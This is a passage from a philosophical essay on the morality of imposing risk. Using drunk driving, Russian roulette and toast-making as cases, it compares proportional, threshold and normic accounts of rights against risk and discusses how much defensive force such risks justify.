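The official count also includes deaths that alcohol did not cause. NHTSA warns that "alcohol-impaired" means only that a drunk driver was in the crash, and sometimes the sober driver was at fault. Judging by the table above, correcting for this would reduce the estimate by only about a seventh. When one driver in ten is drunk, the drunk driver's error causes 117 of the 126 mixed crashes and the sober driver's causes 9. The drunk drivers would still have caused 9 if they had been sober, so alcohol accounts for 108.

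Finally, "drunk" covers a wide range. In 2024, 68 per cent of the deaths were in crashes with a driver at 0.15 per cent or higher, nearly twice the legal limit. An average over all drunk trips is therefore likely to overstate the danger from someone just over the limit and understate it for someone far over it. Because of the survey's wording, people may also have reported mainly trips on which they felt very drunk, and one in 27,000 could be about right for those trips. It is probably much too high for an average trip over the limit.

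The one-in-a-million figure rests on data over thirty years old. Tefft and Dunn find that the cost drinking drivers impose on others fell between 1983 and 2012, even though their risk relative to sober drivers rose. They suggest that safer technology helped sober drivers more than drunk ones. Both trends sharply reversed in the five years after 2012.

Neither estimate includes injuries. NHTSA puts the total harm from alcohol-impaired crashes in 2019, including injuries, property damage and lost quality of life, at $296 billion. These crashes killed 10,196 people that year. At $10.6 million per death, based on the CDC's figures for 2022, the harm from those deaths would be about $108 billion, so the total harm is nearly three times the harm from deaths alone. This is rough, because the two agencies may count costs differently, but it suggests that the expected harm of a drunk trip is equivalent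 to about three millionths of a death on the lower estimate and one ten-thousandth on the higher.

### Is a drunk trip a trivial wrong?

On the proportional view, if killing someone is 600 units of wrong, a ten-mile drunk trip is between 0.002 and 0.06 units, including injuries. One pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, at 100 units, is as wrong as between 1,600 and 60,000 drunk trips. If someone who dies in a crash loses 40 years of life, a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone takes an expected 21 minutes of life from other people, and a one-in-27,000 chance takes about 13 hours.

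Drunk driving may not be much worse than wasting 21 minutes of someone's time, though most people think it is. The philosopher Douglas Husak raised the question in *Is Drunk Driving a Serious Offense?* (1994). In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey count him among those who think drunk driving is a less serious wrong than others have claimed, although he agrees that it is wrong and should be illegal.

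Husak discusses whether anyone who calls drunk driving a serious wrong must also condemn a lot of sober driving. By Levitt and Porter's figures, a legally drunk driver is 13 times as dangerous per mile as a sober one. If the danger to others is what makes drunk driving wrong, then driving ten miles drunk is exactly as wrong as driving 130 miles sober. Few people see anything wrong with driving 130 miles sober to visit a friend. So either that drive is also a serious wrong, or drunk driving is not, or drunk driving is a serious wrong because of something besides the risk.

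The philosopher Stephen Kershnar applied similar reasoning to punishment in "Are drunk-driving laws too harsh?", a 2016 column in the newspaper Observer Today. He holds that punishment should be proportional to the offender's blameworthiness, or perhaps to blameworthiness multiplied by the harm the offender caused or risked. He says a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent is three times as likely as usual to be in a fatal crash, which is about 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, he calculates, someone who drove the average distance each year and was always drunk would be in a fatal crash less than once every 2,000 years.

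Kershnar compares drunk driving with risks that we hardly punish. He cites one estimate that being drunk adds as much danger as being 70 and driving at night rather than 40 and driving by day, and another that using a mobile phone while driving is as dangerous as being drunk. Yet a first drunk-driving conviction in New York brings a license suspension of at least six months and costs the driver about $10,000 in fines, legal fees, lost wages and higher insurance. Kershnar answers the objection that harsh penalties deter people by arguing that a twenty-year sentence for cheating on taxes would also deter people but still be unjust.

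His figures are low for drunk drivers in general, because they describe someone only just over the limit. On Levitt and Porter's estimate of one death per 10 million miles, a permanently drunk motorist who drove 13,500 miles a year would kill somebody else about once every 740 years. That is still a very long time, so the higher estimate hardly weakens the argument. The comparison with phones and tiredness is less convincing, since it might equally show that we are too lenient about both.

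The $10,000 penalty that Kershnar considers too harsh is close to the fine that would make drunk drivers pay for the expected harm of all their trips. Levitt and Porter put that fine at $8,000, which Freakonomics, a website to which Levitt contributes, converts to $10,500 in 2013 dollars. The two sides can both be right, because they are answering different questions. A penalty of $10,000 is about right as a price that has to cover the thousands of trips on which nobody gets caught. But it is thousands of times too high if the penalty should be what someone deserves for one trip, and desert depends only on expected harm.

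### Having no good reason to drive

One reply is that drunk driving is wrong because the risk is so easy to avoid. The sober driver who goes 130 miles to see a friend may have no safer way to get there, while the drunk driver could have taken a taxi, asked a friend for a lift or waited until morning. Bhargava and Berkey take this view, arguing that when two means to an end are equally available and comparably effective, but one puts others at significantly higher risk of death or injury, we must use the safer one, even if it is modestly more burdensome. They draw on Bonnie Steinbock, who thinks it reasonable to ask people to accept even great inconvenience to avoid killing others, and add that staying off the road when drunk is rarely that inconvenient.

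This explains why a drunk trip is impermissible when a sober trip of equal risk is not, and it is compatible with the proportional view. The reason against each trip is equally strong, but only the sober driver has a good enough reason to make the trip anyway. It does not explain why the wrong should be grave. If I throw a pebble over a wall for no reason, with a tiny chance of bruising someone, I act wrongly, but only very slightly.

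If we simply compare costs, it isn't obvious that the drunk driver's reason is too weak to justify the risk. At $10.6 million per death, and with injuries included, the expected harm of a ten-mile trip is about $30 on the lower estimate and $1,100 on the higher. If a taxi costs $40, then on the lower estimate the driver could claim that the expected harm of driving home drunk is less than the fare he saves. This is a problem for anyone who multiplies harm by probability and weighs the result against the agent's savings, dollar for dollar.

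But the proportional view does not determine how to weigh the driver's savings. Someone who holds it can consistently add that a person who gains from a risk should give his own convenience much less weight than the safety of strangers who gain nothing. An expected harm to others of $30 could then easily outweigh a $40 fare. The driver could also have avoided most of the cost by making plans before his first drink.

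### Repeated drunk driving

Another reply is that few people drive drunk only once, so we should judge the habit. Suppose someone drives ten miles home drunk twice a week for forty years, which is about 4,200 trips. If each trip has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, he has about a 0.4 per cent chance of killing at least one person over his lifetime. If the chance per trip is one in 27,000, his lifetime chance is about 14 per cent, a little below the risk of pulling the trigger once on the sleeper in Russian roulette.

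The proportional view can accept this. It implies that the habit is thousands of times as wrong as one trip, which seems correct, and that someone who resolves at twenty to drive home drunk for the rest of his life has made a much worse decision than someone who does it once after a wedding. But the reply doesn't show that the trip after the wedding is any worse, because the guest isn't responsible for forty years of trips he will never take.

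Driving records give only modest support for treating a typical drunk driver as a habitual one. NHTSA finds that 6 per cent of drunk drivers in fatal crashes in 2024 had a conviction for driving while intoxicated in the previous five years, compared with 2 per cent of drivers in such crashes with no alcohol in their blood. But police detect so few drunk trips that a clean record is weak evidence that someone rarely drives drunk.

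So anyone who believes that a single drunk trip is a grave wrong has to explain most of its gravity by something other than the expected harm. The alternative is to accept that it is a small wrong which millions of people commit, with terrible results in total. Those results would be reason enough to ban drunk driving and enforce the ban strictly, but on this view we would be wrong to think that a drunk driver who gets home safely has done something terrible.

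### If much safer cars become available

Bhargava and Berkey's principle implies that driving sober could become wrong. Suppose that fully automated cars, which need no human attention, become as easy to obtain as ordinary cars, cost about the same, serve people's purposes equally well, and put others at significantly less risk. Driving yourself would then be needlessly dangerous, and Bhargava and Berkey conclude that it would be wrong for the same reason that drunk driving is wrong now. They quote Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard's remark that a human driver would be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot".

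One objection is that some people love driving. Bhargava and Berkey reply that losing this pleasure is a modest burden, and that nobody would accept drunk driving on the grounds that it lets people enjoy both a night's drinking and the convenience of their own car. Anyone who wants to drive for fun could use a race track. They also deny that their principle already requires us to take the bus, since buses are often slower, less flexible and less private, and so are less effective or more than modestly burdensome. They accept that someone who owns an ordinary car could keep driving it for a time, because replacing it would be expensive.

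The argument about permissibility seems sound if one accepts the principle. It also shows that an act can be impermissible without being gravely wrong. After the automated car goes on sale, a sober driver's ten-mile trip still has about a one in 13 million chance of killing someone, by Levitt and Porter's figures, but he no longer has a good reason to take that chance.

Bhargava and Berkey say that even a 5 or 10 per cent increase in risk is significant when imposed on a large population. If driving yourself were 10 per cent more dangerous than using an automated car, the needless part of the risk on a ten-mile trip would be about one in 140 million. Driving the same trip drunk instead of sober adds more than a hundred times that much risk. On the proportional view, then, both could be wrong for the same reason, but driving drunk would be far worse. Even if automated cars never killed anyone,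 so that all the risk of a sober trip was needless, that risk would be one in 13 million, a twelfth of what being drunk adds.

### Which probability applies to this driver?

All of these figures are averages, but the risk a particular drunk driver poses depends on his blood alcohol level, the road and the time of night. According to NHTSA, deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes in 2023 ranged from 0.17 per 100 million vehicle miles in Minnesota and Utah to 0.68 in South Carolina. These rates depend on how many people drive drunk in each state as well as on how dangerous those drivers are. Should a drunk driver in South Carolina estimate the risk he poses from the figures for his state, for men of his age, or for country roads at 2 a.m.?

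This is the reference-class problem. If the probability of an event is how often it happens in similar cases, its value depends on which cases count as similar. A very broad class leaves out factors that obviously matter, but a class as narrow as this driver on this road with this much alcohol in his blood contains too few cases, possibly only one, to estimate a probability from.

Drunk drivers can use the problem as an excuse. Suppose a man says that the averages don't apply to him, because he has driven home drunk a thousand times without hurting anyone, knows every bend and always goes slowly. His record is almost no evidence that he is safer than average. If the average risk of killing someone is one in a million per trip, 99.9 per cent of drunk drivers with that risk would also have killed nobody in a thousand trips. If he were ten times as dangerous, his chance of a clean record would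 still be 99 per cent. Having fewer minor accidents than other drunk drivers would be better evidence, but he probably doesn't know how many they have.

The driver's confidence also matters to how we should judge him. Lazar thinks that how wrong an act is depends on the probability of harm the agent sincerely assigns. On that view, a man too drunk to realise he is dangerous does almost nothing wrong by driving. It seems better to use the probability his evidence supports, or to judge his earlier decision to start drinking with his car outside.

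In *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, Burri (2022) argues that moral principles should not refer to the numerical risk that an individual imposes. She takes the relevant probability to be the degree of belief that a conscientious and statistically expert reasoner would have, given the agent's evidence. She assumes, for the sake of argument, that the right reference class is defined by every factor this reasoner considers relevant. But she argues that the reasoner will usually know of more relevant factors than anyone has data on.

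In Burri's main example, you want to know how likely you are to cause an accident by walking Faustus, your good-natured Pit Bull. National statistics suggest a chance of 0.00000137 per hour. Finding studies of every factor that makes your case unusual could take weeks, which is too much to ask of someone who wants to walk a dog. Using the national figure as it stands would ignore things you know to be relevant. You could instead guess, multiplying by ten for the breed and by two for living in a crowded area, then dividing by five for your experience, by two for his temperament and by two again for the leash, which brings you back to 0.00000137. But you have no idea whether an expert would make the same adjustments, and if you like walking your dog, you will be tempted to make ones that lower the estimate.

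Burri concludes that a principle that refers to individual risks fails whether moral principles are supposed to guide people or only to identify what makes acts right or wrong. In the second case, the ideal reasoner would refuse to give a number when faced with factors she cannot quantify, so there would often be no fact about whether walking the dog or driving the car is permissible. Burri finds this implausible for such ordinary activities. One could reply that the ideal reasoner would collect the missing data, but Burri thinks this stretches the idea of evidence available to the agent too far.

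She would rely instead on rules of due care. Society uses statistics about the whole population to set rules, such as a requirement to keep dogs on leashes, and individuals should generally follow them. They may make an exception when a rule's purpose clearly doesn't apply to them, and should do more than the rule requires when merely following it would defeat its purpose. The legal blood alcohol limit fits this model well. A driver at 0.07 per cent who hasn't slept for two days is within the limit but shouldn't drive. The man who thinks he drives well when drunk may not exempt himself, because he has no good evidence that the limit's purpose doesn't apply to him.

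This is excellent advice for someone deciding whether to drive, but it is less effective as an objection to the proportional view, which is about how serious a wrong is. If permissibility depends on whether a risk is above some limit, an uncertain risk can leave us unable to say whether an act is permissible. But we can reasonably give the seriousness of a wrong as a range. Leaving injuries aside, if we know only that a drunk trip has between a one-in-a-million and a one-in-27,000 chance of killing someone, then it is between a millionth and a 27,000th as wrong as killing them.

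Burri herself accepts that bounds can be enough. Her example is an expert handler with a friendly Labrador on a leash in the countryside. Every relevant factor makes this case safer than average, so the average risk is an upper limit. The average isn't an upper limit for a drunk driver, because some things about him raise the risk and others lower it. But we can still set a very generous limit. Even if his risk is a hundred times the higher estimate, his chance of killing someone is about one in 270, far below the one in six of Russian roulette.

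Comparing a driver with himself also removes many of the unknowns, because his eyesight, his car and the bends in the road are the same whether he is drunk or sober. We don't need to quantify them to know that drinking makes his trip more dangerous, but we would need those numbers to say exactly how much more. Setting the rules of due care that Burri prefers requires population-wide versions of the same numbers. It is hard to see how anyone could choose between a limit of 0.08 per cent and one of 0.05, for example, without estimating how many people each would save.

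## Rights against being exposed to risk

The expected harm of one drunk trip is too small to make the trip a grave wrong. Someone who still thinks it is one might say that the driver violates the rights of the people he passes, whether or not he hits them. Hitting them would certainly violate their rights, but how high must the risk of hitting them be before the risk alone violates their rights?

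In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considers whether an act violates someone's rights when its expected harm to her, meaning the possible harm multiplied by its probability, reaches a certain value. The problem is where to set that value. It could be the smallest harm that violates someone's rights when it is certain, but Nozick points out that the natural-rights tradition counts stealing even a penny or a pin as a violation. If a death is equivalent to losing $10.6 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone has an expected harm of about a penny. A cutoff that low would turn a great many ordinary acts into violations.

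Nozick suspected that it may be a mistake to ask how probable a harm must be before risking it violates someone's rights. Probability varies continuously, so any threshold between 0 and 1 will look arbitrary. A better theory might sort risky acts by some feature other than probability, and so forbid one act while permitting another with a higher expected harm. He knew of no satisfactory theory of this kind.

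### Any risk at all

The simplest answer is that no chance is too slight. McCarthy calls this the Risk Thesis: we have a right that other people not impose risks of harm on us. It explains how someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeper can infringe her right even if the gun doesn't fire. (To infringe a right is to act against it; to violate it is to do so without sufficient justification.)

Nearly everything we do puts somebody at risk. In Smith's example, A makes toast, which has a minute chance, say one in a billion, of starting a fire that kills his neighbour B. If B has a right against any such risk, and nobody may ever act against a right, A may not make toast, drive or light a candle. Sune Holm's *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways for believers in rights to avoid this conclusion, which are to set a threshold or to give up the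 idea that rights are absolute.

A third possibility is to write the exceptions into the right. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, argues that people have a right not to bear risks of relevant harm without sufficient reason and a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk, and that each right limits the other. He distinguishes two kinds of risk: those we could not generally prohibit without unduly restricting people's freedom, and those we could not generally permit without unduly damaging the well-being of the people exposed. The toast case belongs to the first kind and the roulette case to the second.

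McCarthy argues that if your right is only that others not act impermissibly, it cannot explain which acts are permissible. Steigleder's version of this approach avoids the circularity only if he can say which reasons are sufficient without first deciding which risks are acceptable.

### Only high risks

According to the High Risk Thesis, we have a right only against risks above some threshold. If the threshold is one in 500,000, ordinary Russian roulette infringes a right and making toast does not. Some philosophers use thresholds in a similar way to limit absolute duties. Two cases raise problems for the High Risk Thesis.

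Suppose that A has 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, and that one chamber of one revolver holds a bullet. A takes a revolver without knowing whether it is the loaded one, spins the cylinder and plays Russian roulette on B. B's risk of death is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, so on the threshold view A has infringed no right. Smith thinks the act still has the marks of a rights infringement that he finds in ordinary roulette, and he is inclined to think that even extreme force and severe punishment could be justified. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, since A can add revolvers until the risk falls below the new one.

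The other case comes from McCarthy, who adapted it from the philosopher Dennis McKerlie. A man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical, and the safe way of doing so is expensive. He could dump it in a pond, which in Smith's version gives his one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. Or he could pour it into a river, which gives each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance. If the million risks are independent, the probability that at least one person comes to harm is

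1 − (999,999/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent (Smith gives 64). Yet with a threshold between one in a thousand and one in a million, using the pond infringes the neighbour's right and using the river infringes nobody's. As far as rights go, he should choose the river.

The 63 per cent figure assumes that the risks are independent, which is doubtful for people who share a river. If the chemical would harm either all of them or none, the chance that anyone comes to harm is only one in a million. But the expected number of victims is one either way, compared with a thousandth for the pond, so on the proportional view the river case is a thousand times as bad however the risks are linked.

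The table shows how many people's rights each act infringes, assuming that the harm is death, that killing is 600 units of wrong, and that the threshold is one in 500,000.

| Act | Risk to each person | Wrong on the proportional view | Infringements, Risk Thesis | Infringements, High Risk Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making toast | 1 in a billion | 0.0000006 | 1 | 0 |
| Roulette with 100,000 revolvers | 1 in 600,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 0 |
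| Pond | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| River | 1 in a million | 600 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

A defender of thresholds might apply the threshold to the chance that anyone at all is harmed. This would rule out pouring the chemical into the river, but it would no longer be an account of each person's rights, because someone living downstream has no obvious claim that a stranger ten miles away be safe. It seems better to say that rights are only part of morality, and that pouring the chemical is wrong because it will probably hurt somebody, even if it infringes nobody's rights. This answer is sensible, but it means that the right against risk doesn't explain the wrong in one of the worst cases. The answer also doesn't explain why low-risk roulette is wrong, since the expected harm there is tiny too.

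### Rights that other reasons can outweigh

McCarthy's solution is to return to the Risk Thesis and deny that rights are absolute. Suppose that while you are away on holiday, someone will die unless they take a little of a drug you have plenty of. They may take it. But they still infringe your right, since you own the drug, and this is why they owe you compensation afterwards. They could not have taken it just for a pleasure like that of drinking a glass of wine, or if you had needed it to save your own life.

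Drawing on cases like this, McCarthy adopts Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that infringing a right is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person whose right it is. On this view, A infringes B's right by making toast, but permissibly, because the burden, discounted by its probability, is so slight that A's breakfast outweighs it. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation imposes so great a burden that normally no amount of good would justify it. Choosing the river infringes a million rights and choosing the pond infringes only one. McCarthy thinks this explains why the river is no better, though he admits that philosophers don't understand well how rights add up.

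If infringing a right creates a duty to compensate, A may owe his neighbour compensation for the risk he imposes every time he makes toast. McCarthy answers that a guarantee to pay for any resulting harm is already full compensation for the risk. Someone who faces a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 could receive either $10 now or a promise of $100 if the loss occurs. Both are worth the same in advance to anyone who is risk-neutral about such sums. The promise is also far easier to administer. For a one-in-10,000 risk, paying for every exposure would require about 10,000 times as many transactions as paying only for harm, and somebody would have to work out the probability each time.

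The arrangement works less well for death, since the victim cannot collect. Nozick suggests that people could sell a company the right to any such payment while they are alive, but he concedes that the person who dies would not receive full compensation.

Critics have the more basic objection that McCarthy's view gives rights too little weight. Smith finds it jarring that someone's rights could count for less than a wish for toast. He agrees that rights are not absolute and that McCarthy may take the drug, but one can accept this and still hold that a small pleasure never justifies infringing a right.

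McCarthy suspects that our reluctance to accept trivial infringements is left over from the belief that rights are absolute. He also thinks we don't take risks seriously enough, especially small ones that fall on very many people, and that accepting the Risk Thesis might help.

He could also point to Nozick's penny, since stealing it is surely a trivial infringement. But the example also supports his critics. By the earlier figures, stealing a penny from B does the same expected harm as making toast next door to him, yet A may make toast without asking and may not take a penny from B's coat just because he would enjoy having it.

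One explanation is that A can easily ask for the penny, whereas requiring him to consult everyone nearby before using a toaster would be absurdly burdensome. McCarthy says something similar about consent, which he thinks we should normally seek unless doing so is too burdensome. Another explanation is that theft is wrong for reasons that have little to do with the size of the loss, in which case expected harm does not fully measure what rights protect.

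### Roulette and toast at equal probability

Russian roulette with about 167 million revolvers would be as dangerous as making toast, but it would still seem much worse. Under the Risk Thesis both acts infringe a right, and under the High Risk Thesis neither does, so any moral difference between them must come from something else.

McCarthy explains this in terms of intention. The roulette player intends to impose the risk. Someone out for a Sunday drive in the country may be just as dangerous to a person living near the road, but only foresees the risk.

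Smith tests this with two variations. In the first, A's toaster is broken, and someone offers to make him toast if he will play low-risk roulette on B. A wants only the toast and may even regret endangering B, but pulling the trigger for toast seems hardly any better than doing it for the thrill. In the second, A doesn't want toast and turns on his toaster only to give B a tiny chance of dying. His motive is nasty, but if B broke A's fingers to stop him, or even just smashed the toaster, our sympathies would switch to A.

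These cases seem to show that intention cannot explain most of the difference. If intending a risk made it a hundred times as hard to justify, intending a one-in-a-billion chance of death would count the same as merely foreseeing a one-in-ten-million chance. McCarthy's own example of a morally insignificant risk is the one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone by driving past her. If intention instead added a large fixed wrong, the malicious toast-maker would be nearly as bad as the roulette player.

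Nozick suggests that we might permit mining and trains but prohibit compulsory Russian roulette because roulette lacks their social value, even if a gun with enough chambers would make it no more dangerous to passers-by. He also observes that almost everyone drives and hardly anyone plays roulette, though he uses this mainly to decide who deserves compensation for being forbidden to do something. Forbidding an epileptic to drive takes away an important part of normal life, which forbidding someone to play roulette does not.

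Smith doubts that social value makes much difference. If toasters were rare, making toast would not become equivalent to roulette. Nor would roulette become acceptable in a society that treated it as an important tradition, as the villagers treat their lottery in Shirley Jackson's story *The Lottery*. Nozick sees another problem, that the answer depends on how we describe an act. Playing roulette on people is unusual, but it is also a dangerous way of "having fun", and having fun is normal.

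Charles Fried's proposal, which Nozick discusses, is a better version of the idea. It holds that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks because each gains the freedom to pursue his own ends. B accepts the danger from A's toaster and gets to use his own. It is hard to see what B would gain from a general permission to play roulette. But the proposal is better at explaining why roulette falls outside the bargain than why playing it is so serious. It also has difficulty with children, some of whom die from other people's risks before they are old enough to impose any.

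Someone who holds the proportional view can explain the difference between roulette and making toast without appealing to intentions or traditions. Roulette has no benefit, and an act with some expected harm and no benefit is impermissible whether the chance of killing is one in six or one in a billion. Making toast has a small benefit, but one far larger than its expected harm. This account needs no threshold, and roulette remains impermissible even if more revolvers are added to lower the risk.

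McCarthy's Sunday drive is a problem for this reply, because he stipulates that the drive and the game give equal pleasure. The defender can answer that pleasure in endangering people doesn't count as a justification, or counts for much less than pleasure in the countryside. That answer covers the thrill-seeker, but the man with the broken toaster gets an innocent benefit. The defender still has to explain why a slice of toast justifies a one-in-a-billion risk in the kitchen but not in his case.

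Exposing someone to a one in a billion risk may seem wrong because it is very hard to believe the risk is that small. Suppose someone aims a revolver at a sleeper's head after assuring you that only one gun in 100,000 has a bullet in it. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that he is wrong and this gun has a bullet in one of its six chambers, the sleeper's risk is at least one in 600, a thousand times the stipulated one in 600,000. People who handle guns learn to treat every gun as loaded, and our reaction to the example may reflect that training more than the stipulated odds.

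We could test this by removing the guns. Suppose A gets his toast by pressing a button on a thoroughly tested machine that draws a number between one and a billion and kills B if it draws a seven. Pressing the button still seems worse than using a toaster, though perhaps not by as much as in the case with guns. So the reply probably explains some of the reaction.

The view that wrongness scales with probability has more trouble with severity. Low-risk roulette with 100,000 revolvers comes to a thousandth of a unit. That is less than twice the risk of killing someone on a ten-mile drunk drive by the lower estimate, and much less than that risk by the higher one. Playing for no reason makes the game impermissible but not gravely wrong. Yet Smith thinks the player might deserve severe punishment. A defender of the view can reply that Smith is judging the player, whose indifference to B's life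 is appalling, and that blame need not scale with probability even if the gravity of a wrong does. This is a respectable reply, but it would mean that much of our apparent horror at the act is directed at the player.

With a billion revolvers, the chance of killing B is one in 6 billion, so defenders of the proportional view must also accept that roulette has less expected harm than making toast. Smith takes this as a reason not to judge risks by expected utility alone.

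### Probable outcomes and normal outcomes

Smith's explanation is that an outcome can be very improbable and still be normal. The bullet has to be in some chamber, and it is no stranger for it to be in the one that lines up with the barrel than in any other. If the gun went off, nobody would ask how it could have happened. The same is true of a lottery draw, where the winning numbers were very unlikely to come up but need no more explanation than any others would.

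A fatal fire from a slice of toast is different because there would have to be some explanation of how it started, how it took hold and why A failed to put it out or raise the alarm. Perhaps the wiring was faulty, or there was a gas leak.

Smith makes this precise by ranking possible worlds, or complete ways things could have gone, by how normal they are. The most normal worlds have rank zero. An outcome's abnormality, given an act, is the difference in rank between the most normal worlds where the act has that outcome and the most normal worlds where someone performs the act. Being shot in roulette has an abnormality of zero, however many revolvers there are, because B dies in some of the most normal worlds where A plays. B's death from the toaster has a high abnormality. Smith calls risk in this sense normic risk, which is greater when the harm would be less abnormal.

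He then proposes the Normic High Risk Thesis, which gives each of us a right against high normic risks of harm. Roulette infringes this right, but making toast doesn't. The thesis also gives the correct verdict in both of Smith's variations, since A's reasons don't affect how normal it would be for B to die. This is the sort of theory Nozick hoped for, because it uses something other than probability to distinguish the risks that infringe a right from those that don't.

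Smith accepts that doubling the number of revolvers halves B's risk and may make the game morally less bad. His view is therefore compatible with the formula F + pH, and it suggests a way to avoid applying the fixed wrong, F, to a drive to the shops. If F applies only when harm would be a normal outcome, then with F set at 50, the wrong of playing roulette with 100,000 revolvers is 50.001, while the wrong of making toast is almost zero.

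Smith tentatively appeals to responsibility to explain why people would have a right against normal outcomes in particular. If the toast starts a fatal fire, A is not fully responsible, because the death also depends on things outside his knowledge and control. But the roulette player is fully responsible if he kills B, however unlikely that was.

People may not think of risk in this way. In *Varieties of Risk*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) surveyed 105 people about two imaginary bombs described by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. One goes off if six particular numbers come up in the national lottery. The other goes off only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, a weak football team beats Manchester United by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates odds of 14 million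 to one for each bomb.

Most respondents judged the two bombs equally risky, as they should if risk is just probability, but they tended to prefer the second bomb. They might have felt that its explosion would be more abnormal, or they might not have believed the odds they were given. Ebert and colleagues got a quote of 5,000 to one for a football result like Pritchard's. If all three events are independent and that unlikely, the true odds against all three happening are 125 billion to one.

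Normic risk also has strange results for groups. The probability that someone comes to harm grows as more people face a risk, but how abnormal it would be for someone to come to harm depends only on the person whose harm would be least abnormal. Adding equally safe people therefore never makes the group less safe in the normic sense. If anyone drinking from the river might normally swallow a harmful dose, pouring the chemical into it infringes a million rights and is worse than using the pond. Suppose instead that a high fence and trespass laws keep people away from the river but, with so many people, there is still a 63 per cent chance that someone gets in and comes to harm. Any such injury would need a special explanation, so using the river infringes no rights and, other things being equal, is the better choice.

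Smith accepts this, and notes that anyone who climbed the fence would share the responsibility. But the victims need not be at fault. Suppose a company knows that one in a million of its toasters has a hidden defect that will kill the owner, and it sells 10 million of them, so it should expect ten deaths. Each death would be an abnormal event with a special explanation, so by Smith's thesis the company may have infringed nobody's right against risk. Yet if the company could cheaply fix the defect, something must be wrong with selling the toasters, and the ten expected deaths readily explain what. Smith allows that morality may include more than individual rights, and it would have to if selling the toasters is wrong but infringes nobody's rights.

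The idea might explain why a drunk trip seems so much worse than a longer sober one that is equally dangerous. We ask what went wrong when a sober driver kills someone, but when a drunk driver does, his being drunk may seem to be enough of an explanation. The death would then be a fairly normal outcome of what he did.

This depends on how we describe the act, however. Smith notes that different descriptions can give different assessments of risk, and that a complete theory would need a principled way to choose between them. Most drunk drivers get home safely, and a death usually requires something besides the drunk driving, such as a pedestrian stepping out at the wrong moment. A drunk trip seems to fall between the roulette and toast cases, but Smith's account doesn't settle how close it is to either.

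### Using force against a risk-taker

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), almost everyone except strict pacifists agrees that you may kill someone who is culpably trying to kill you, if that is the only way to save your life. It is less clear how much force you may use against someone who will probably not hurt you.

Most theories require the harm a defender causes to be proportionate to the harm she averts. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, points out that this is puzzling when Shooter plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate, Target. If the chamber is empty and risk is not itself a harm, there is no harm to avert, yet it seems permissible for a rescuer to use force against Shooter. The strength of Target's right raises the same puzzle, since many theories measure a right's strength by how much harm its holder would suffer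 if others ignored it.

Expected harm provides an answer to both. McCarthy holds that we may use force to prevent impermissible infringements of rights, as long as the force is not too great for the size of the risk. B may not use any force to stop A making toast, because the risk this imposes on B is permissible. If a risk is impermissible, B may use more force the more probable and the more serious the harm is.

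A strict version, on which a defender may do no more harm than she can expect to prevent, is too severe. It would forbid killing the player of ordinary Russian roulette, since his death would be certain and the sleeper's has a probability of only one in six. But we can give less weight to harm that falls on someone culpable. If it counts for a hundredth as much, a defender may kill to prevent any risk of death of at least 1 per cent, which includes ordinary roulette. In roulette with 100,000 revolvers, she may do harm equal to at most one six-thousandth of a death. If the player has 40 years left to live, that equals about two and a half days of life. She could wrestle the gun from him and leave him bruised, but probably not break his arm.

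Smith thinks the rescuer could do much more. Some of the appeal of his view surely comes from imagining a rescuer who doesn't know about the other 99,999 revolvers. On her evidence, the gun may well be loaded, and she is permitted to act on that. To test the view fairly, we have to suppose she knows the risk is one in 600,000. If rescuers shot the player dead in 600,000 such games, they would kill 600,000 people and save, on average, one. Smith could reply that every player was infringing someone's right, and that the sleepers' rights matter as well as their lives. Even so, it is hard to believe that the rescuers acted proportionately.

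The amount of harm at stake matters as well as its probability. Suppose the player has a detonator instead of a gun, with the same one-in-600,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is now about 1.7, and shooting him seems justified if nothing else will stop him. This judgment fits the view that permissible force depends on expected harm, and it is hard to explain if the low probability alone rules out lethal force against him.

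Probability can also change after someone acts. A careful driver imposes a very small risk when she sets out, but if her brakes fail and her car heads for a pedestrian, the risk becomes high. In *Morally permissible risk imposition and liability to defensive harm*, Burri (2020) asks whether such a driver becomes liable to defensive harm because she chose an activity that was permissible but foreseeably risky. If liability depends on the wrong she did by setting out, it should be slight or non-existent. If the pedestrian may nevertheless use lethal force against her, that permission must rest mainly on the size of the present danger, and we can infer little from it about how wrong it was to drive.

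Suppose a rescuer is about to kill Shooter, the roulette player, to protect Target from a one-in-600,000 risk. If killing her would be disproportionate, she keeps her right not to be killed, and people may usually defend their rights. Bowen observes that we might not want to say that Shooter may defend herself against the rescuer. But she doesn't need to, because she can put down the gun.

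## Absolute prohibitions when the outcome is uncertain

McCarthy thinks enough good can justify acting against someone's rights. Absolutists deny this for some kinds of act. Kant held that we must keep our promises whatever the consequences, and Elizabeth Anscombe held that we must never knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. An absolutist about killing thinks nobody may ever kill an innocent person, even to save a million others. Does this view also forbid an act that might kill an innocent person but probably won't?

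Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that two simple absolutist rules about risk fail. A rule against every act that might kill an innocent person would forbid nearly everything, including driving a friend to the airport. Hardly anything is certain, so absolutists who forbid only acts that are certain to kill an innocent person would permit nearly everything. Under that rule, a large enough benefit could justify firing a fully loaded revolver at a sleeper's head, because the shot might miss.

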